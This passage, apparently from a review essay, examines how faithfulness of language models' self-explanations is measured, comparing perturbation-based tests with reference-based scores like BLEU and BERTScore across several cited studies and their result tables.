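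The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Zaman and Srivastava altered them by stating the new facts in the prompt, and used prepared explanations that made the difference between the two models explicit. In each cell below, Qwen's result comes first and Gemma's second:

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.554, 0.540 | 0.345, 0.898 | 0.551, 0.466 | 0.475, 0.560 |
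| Simulatability | 0.013, 0.077 | 0.008, 0.007 | 0.011, 0.011 | 0.005, 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| Early answering | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
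| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

No measure consistently beat chance. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight results above 0.50, but only five were significantly above it, and the highest was 0.609. The filler-token measure did very well on fact-checking with Qwen but very badly with Gemma. On multi-step reasoning, no measure was significantly better than chance.

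The results near zero are misleading because the formula counts ties as failures. Simulatability and counterfactual edits gave yes-or-no results, or close to it, which made ties common. For example, if an inserted adjective doesn't change the answer, both explanations pass the test and tie. A score of 0.000 means the test never ranked the faithful explanation higher, but it may never have ranked it lower either. With Qwen on fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded how much the answer's probability changed.

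Ties in simulatability also arose because the observer had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations argued for that answer. Mayne and colleagues had observers predict answers to different questions, where the two explanations could lead to different predictions. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about that version, and Zaman and Srivastava did not test the correlation from Siegel and colleagues either.

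In the analogy task, the problem is that the alterations often failed. If an alteration works, the altered model should predict the text of the faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well. When an alteration fails, the explanation labelled faithful may not be faithful, so CC-SHAP's range from 0.345 to 0.898 on this task is hard to interpret.

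Its high scores with Gemma may also have little to do with faithfulness. Every analogy pair contrasts a sentence about capitals with one about cities, and the benchmark tests each pair on only one of the two models. A measure that favoured sentences about cities for any reason could score close to 1. Testing each pair on both models would reveal such a preference, but that isn't possible here because the sentence about cities is faithful to both.

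Scores did not consistently rise with model size. Across three sizes of Qwen2.5, the paraphrasing test's score rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies. Scores also depended on how Zaman and Srivastava altered the models. When they changed Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, the filler test's score on fact-checking dropped from 0.824 to 0.459.

### Objections to testing self-explanations

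Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for the self-explanations of large language models. Most of their objections concern tests that change the input and compare the answers:

- The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Models can react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma, so the change may have nothing to do with the meaning of the edit.
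- Models may answer from stored knowledge and ignore the input, so removing the words an explanation cites may have no effect.
- Edited text can be unnatural, which may cause odd behaviour such as refusals or let a model exploit patterns in the edits.

The objections about trivial changes and unnatural text are most serious for single-word insertions. As a control, a researcher could also insert words or punctuation that shouldn't matter and count how often the answer changes. If inserting "blue" changes answers no more often than inserting an extra comma does, an explanation that leaves out "blue" gives little evidence of being unfaithful.

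Mayne and colleagues partly answer three of the objections. To measure the effect of chance, they had two models answer repeatedly and calculated how well a perfect observer could have predicted the answers. For Qwen3 32B, the normalized gain could have reached 77.8% but was only 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%. Three differently worded prompts gave gains of 26% to 30% for the same model, with overlapping margins of error. Most of their cases were real records, so they didn't need to insert odd words. However, these replies apply only to one method on yes-or-no questions, and the objections still hold for the older tests.

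The objection about stored knowledge is weaker. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, but the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is probably wrong about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point themselves. The inference is less certain when several causes were each sufficient for the answer, because removing one would leave the answer unchanged even if the explanation had identified it correctly.

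They also argue that models have no access to the process that produces their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. A model's own explanations do have an advantage over other models' explanations, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but the advantage is small.

### Comparison with reference-based scores

Reference-based scores are much easier to use than measures that test the model itself. BLEU needs only two texts, while CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example. CC-SHAP also needs output probabilities, which companies often don't provide for closed models. Some faithfulness tests need a second model to write mistakes, paraphrases or predictions, and its errors affect the results.

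Measures that test the model can give the same sentence different scores when it comes from model A and from model B. A score that ignores the model can't, so it is right exactly half the time on balanced pairs like these, no matter how good the references are. Faithfulness measures don't have this limit, and under favourable conditions they can do well. The paraphrasing measure scored 0.936 on counting. But on the same task and model, the filler-tokens measure scored 0.084, which is worse than chance. A researcher who doesn't know in advance whether a measure works on a given task and model can't safely use it to rank explanations.

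That uncertainty makes it important to check the measures against an outside criterion, but few studies do. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did so for its new measures, and one of them, which involves removing the reasoning, ranked two models in the wrong order. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) treats the existing measures only as proxies for faithfulness.

Tests of the model are more useful for finding specific problems than for certifying that an explanation is faithful. If inserting "blue" repeatedly changes an answer, a meaningless insertion doesn't, and the explanation never mentions the color, a researcher has a concrete reason to distrust that explanation. A low BLEU score doesn't provide such a reason. An explanation that mentions "blue" has passed a test on only one word and may still omit whatever else determined the answer.

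## When the reference comes from the model

A human-written reference can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because its writer knew nothing about how the model reached its answer. That changes if researchers test the model and write the reference from the results. Take the two models that labelled the pickup-truck pair a contradiction. If a researcher blanks out the premise, model A, which compared the two sentences, should change its answer, while model B, which used only the word "sleeping", should not. Their references would then differ:

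- Model A: "Without the premise, the answer would change to neutral."
- Model B: "Without the premise, the answer would still be contradiction."

If both models claim that their answer would change, the claim matches model A's reference but not model B's, so the same sentence gets a different grade for each model. With one shared human-written reference, it would have to get the same grade for both.

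Similarity to such a reference is evidence of faithfulness only if the reference is accurate for the model in question and covers the causes that matter, and if the comparison depends on content rather than wording.

A small calculation shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose an explanation says whether removing some text would change the answer, yes or no. The explanation is right with probability f and the reference with probability a. If their errors are independent, then:

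- P(match) = af + (1 − a)(1 − f)

When 90% of the references are right (a = 0.9), perfect explanations match the reference 90% of the time and random guesses match it 50% of the time. At a = 0.5, explanations match half the time, however good they are. The model's errors may also depend on the errors in the references. At a = 0.9, a model that learned to imitate the references, mistakes included, would always match them, although only 90% of its explanations would be right.

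### Three kinds of reference

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to produce references of this kind. (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied ECQA.) A fine-tuned copy of each model explained the original, which stayed fixed, so these are self-explanations only in a loose sense. The references came from three sources:

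- Descriptions of internal features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors, and it is active on a word to the extent that the word's vector points that way. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The references came from Neuronpedia, a public database in which a language model had described each feature after seeing text that activated it.
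- Results of swapping activations. The researchers ran a model on a text such as "Paris is the capital of", but replaced some of the internal vectors at one word with those from "Rome is the capital of". The reference states whether the answer changed and, if so, to what.
- Results of removing input. The model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "The answer is B". The reference states whether the answer would change without the hint, and to which letter.

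The last two kinds of reference are short and follow a template, so Li and colleagues could simply count exact matches. These are the results for explanations of Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Swapping activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen, which suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings. This access may matter less for swapped activations than it appears from the table. A version of Qwen that never received the swapped-in vector still got 59.9%, presumably by inferring the likely outcome from the text and the position of the swap.

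Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change without the hint in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had worded the hint so that about half of the answers would change without it. A human-written reference wouldn't mention the hint either, but a model gets no credit for denying the hint's influence when the reference comes from the model itself.

### Matching the reference and predicting the model

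A feature description can be correct in many wordings, so Li and colleagues scored descriptions in two other ways. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar a description was to the reference. They prompted it to judge whether the description was accurate about when the feature activates, but it saw only the two descriptions, so it could assess only whether they agreed.

The other score tests the description against the model. A second language model, called the simulator, reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The score is Pearson's correlation between the predicted and actual activations. These are the main results for features of Llama 3.1 8B, with both scores multiplied by 100:

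| Source of the description | Similarity to the reference | Prediction of activations |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 100 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explaining itself | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The references score 100 on similarity by definition, but only 43.3 on prediction. Llama's descriptions of its own features matched the references imperfectly, yet predicted the activations 1.8 points better. Someone who took the references as the truth would conclude that Llama's descriptions were much worse, when they were probably at least as good. I would not make a stronger claim from a lead that small, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

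 Li and colleagues themselves say that the model beat the references, and they blame noise in the references.

A model can describe features more accurately than the references it learned from if the mistakes in those references follow no pattern, because it then learns mostly what they get right. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference described it as "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". This was correct, but the judge gave it the lowest possible score. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with that score and attributed 43.5% to poor references, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that are active too rarely to describe well, and about 27% to plain mistakes by the trained model.

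The instruction-tuned explainer (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) had the highest similarity, though its lead over the self-explaining model was not statistically significant. Its prediction score was significantly lower than that of the best explainer, another version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 45.6. Choosing an explainer by similarity would therefore have meant choosing a worse predictor of the model. When the target was instead Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned explainer scored 57.1 on similarity and the self-explaining model scored 43.5. Those results include no prediction scores, so the lead could come from better descriptions or from closer imitation of the references.

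The bottom two rows of the table also swap places. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its reference. This guarantees the right style, and it beat the untrained model by 18.4 points on similarity but lost by 2.7 on prediction. (The untrained model had an advantage, because its results are the best of five attempts.)

Across all nine explainers in the study, the two scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.82. Among the five with the highest similarity, Spearman's coefficient is −0.9. Four of those five are statistically tied on similarity, so the negative sign means little, but similarity did not help distinguish the good explainers. BLEU has the same weakness when comparing good translation systems.

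We can't treat the simulator as the truth either, because it makes mistakes and Li and colleagues trained it partly on Neuronpedia's descriptions. Even with a perfect description of when a feature is active, we still wouldn't know what the feature contributed to a particular answer.

### Human descriptions of neurons

An earlier method, MILAN, used references that came partly from the model and partly from people. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues found the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons in image networks. For each neuron, three people then described what the highlighted parts of its images had in common. MILAN learned from these descriptions to describe new neurons.

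On networks left out of its training, MILAN's descriptions had a BERTScore of 0.31 to 0.38 against the human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for the better of two earlier methods. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.17 to 0.27. For one neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three could describe the same pattern, so a low score against any one of them is weak evidence of a mistake. Hernandez and colleagues presented the comparison as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that MILAN was reliable.

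Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that such a comparison tests whether a description fits the most activating images, which may not be typical of what the neuron does. They instead used an image generator to make pictures from each description, then measured how often a generated picture activated the neuron more than an ordinary control image did. Chance is 0.5, and correct labels for neurons with a known function scored 0.98 or 0.99.

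MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 across six networks, while two other methods scored between 0.73 and 0.96. Part of the gap probably comes from the test, because MILAN often wrote abstract descriptions such as "similar patterns", which are hard to draw.

Hernandez and colleagues also had evidence from the network itself that some of the descriptions were right. They trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct label printed in a corner, then tested it on images with random labels. MILAN identified 300 neurons that seemed to respond to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, whereas deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than 1 point. This experiment is better evidence of the descriptions' accuracy than BERTScore is, because it would have failed if the chosen neurons had nothing to do with text.

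Later researchers still judged methods against the human descriptions. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.382 for its own method, 0.381 for a captioning method and 0.362 for MILAN. It treats its results as support for the goal of faithfully decoding a network's features, but these scores measure only how closely each method's descriptions match what people wrote about the top images.

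### Training on the most influential word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built references from the words that influenced a model's answers. To find these words, they hid each word of an input in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell, which is comprehensiveness for a single word. In "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the most influential word might be "hate". They turned that word into three styles of explanation: the word itself, the sentence with the word blanked out, and a rewritten sentence that should reverse the answer, such as "I love waking up early".

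They called these explanations "pseudo-faithful", and tested them by making the edit and checking whether the model's answer changed. These are the shares that passed for Tulu 2 13B on the sentiment of tweets:

| Explanations | Important word | Blanked-out sentence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.435 |
| Model before training | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.303 |
| Model after training | 0.255 | 0.204 | 0.595 |

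An explanation identical to its reference would get the highest possible similarity score, yet about 70% of the references in the first two styles failed the test. A reference can name the right word and still fail. For example, hiding "hate" might lower the probability of "negative" from 95% to 70%, a large drop that leaves the answer unchanged. Each reference also names only one word. If either "hate" or "awful" alone would be enough for a negative label, hiding one of them changes little, so the method may select a less important word.

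Doi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by evaluating the trained models with the same editing test rather than by similarity. For rewritten sentences, the trained model passed more often than the references had, although the references were tested on a different sample of tweets. Some of that improvement might have counted as error under a similarity score.

Training helped in most settings, but for rewritten sentences on SNLI, the same model's pass rate fell from 0.243 to 0.192. Training on correct labels instead of explanations usually brought little or no gain, so the improvement didn't come just from more practice at the task. Models that learned to name important words in tweets also improved somewhat on SNLI and news headlines, but the other two styles transferred poorly between tasks. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that adding reinforcement learning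 makes this kind of training generalize better.

### References for another model or an earlier version

A reference derived from one model may be wrong for another. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) constructed references for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each stating how removing a hint would change that model's answer. The two models' references agreed on only 53% of examples. Perfectly accurate reports about Qwen would therefore score 53% against Llama's references.

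References can also go out of date. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on reports about its original behaviour, but the training changed some of its answers. They then derived new references from the trained model. Where the old and new references disagreed, the model's reports matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of Reddit stories and 63% for refusals of requests. Grading against the old references would have marked those accurate reports wrong.

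This happened only when training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the reports matched the old references better than the new ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's reports have changed along with its behaviour, and needs to test the current version.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness "is not a property of a dataset". They inserted a word or a user's opinion into each question and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as high as 0.664. But they measured influence only once, before training, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from the model's answers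 shifting to match those measurements rather than from more honest explanations.

### Short reports and free text

Even an accurate and current reference is little use if the comparison rewards wording. Suppose the reference is "The most likely output would change to Answer: C", in the template that Li and colleagues used. Here are two possible reports:

| Report | Correct? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Exact match |
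|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The most likely output would change to Answer: D" | No | 0.89 | 0.86 | No |
| "Without the hint I would have picked C" | Yes | 0.33 | 0 | No |

BLEU scores the wrong report much higher than the correct paraphrase, because the letter that matters is only one word in nine. Exact match gives both reports a score of zero. Li and colleagues could use exact match because they had trained the models to follow the template. For a model without that training, a researcher could extract the predicted letter from each report and compare only the letters.

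Some references can't be reduced to a single letter. *Position* distinguishes explanations of what differs between two nearly identical cases from descriptions of what many cases have in common. A report about a removed hint is of the first type and has one correct answer. A feature description is of the second type and can be too broad, too narrow or partly right, so someone has to judge how closely it must match the reference to count as correct.

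Asking for numbers also avoids the problem of wording. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly assigned weights for the options' attributes, then asked the models what weights they used. As with Zaman and Srivastava's altered models, the researchers knew a cause because they had put it there. They also estimated from the models' choices how well the training had worked. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices, and training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The original models' guesses were almost uncorrelated with the weights, so common sense can't explain the result.

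*Can LLMs Introspect?* cautions that the models may have recalled a stored fact about their preferences without observing their own decision process. This matters less for faithfulness than for introspection, since a report can be accurate however the model arrived at it.

Short reports are precise because they cover very little. "Without the hint, the answer would change to C" identifies one cause, but leaves out why the model trusted the hint and why it would otherwise have chosen C. To grade an ordinary explanation such as "A man leaning over a truck is awake", researchers would have to test many parts of the input, alone and in combination, and then decide which of them the sentence identifies as important. Cheah and colleagues did this for one inserted word or opinion at a time. They detected mentions of an inserted word by searching for its grammatical variants, so an explanation that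 used a synonym would count as omitting it.
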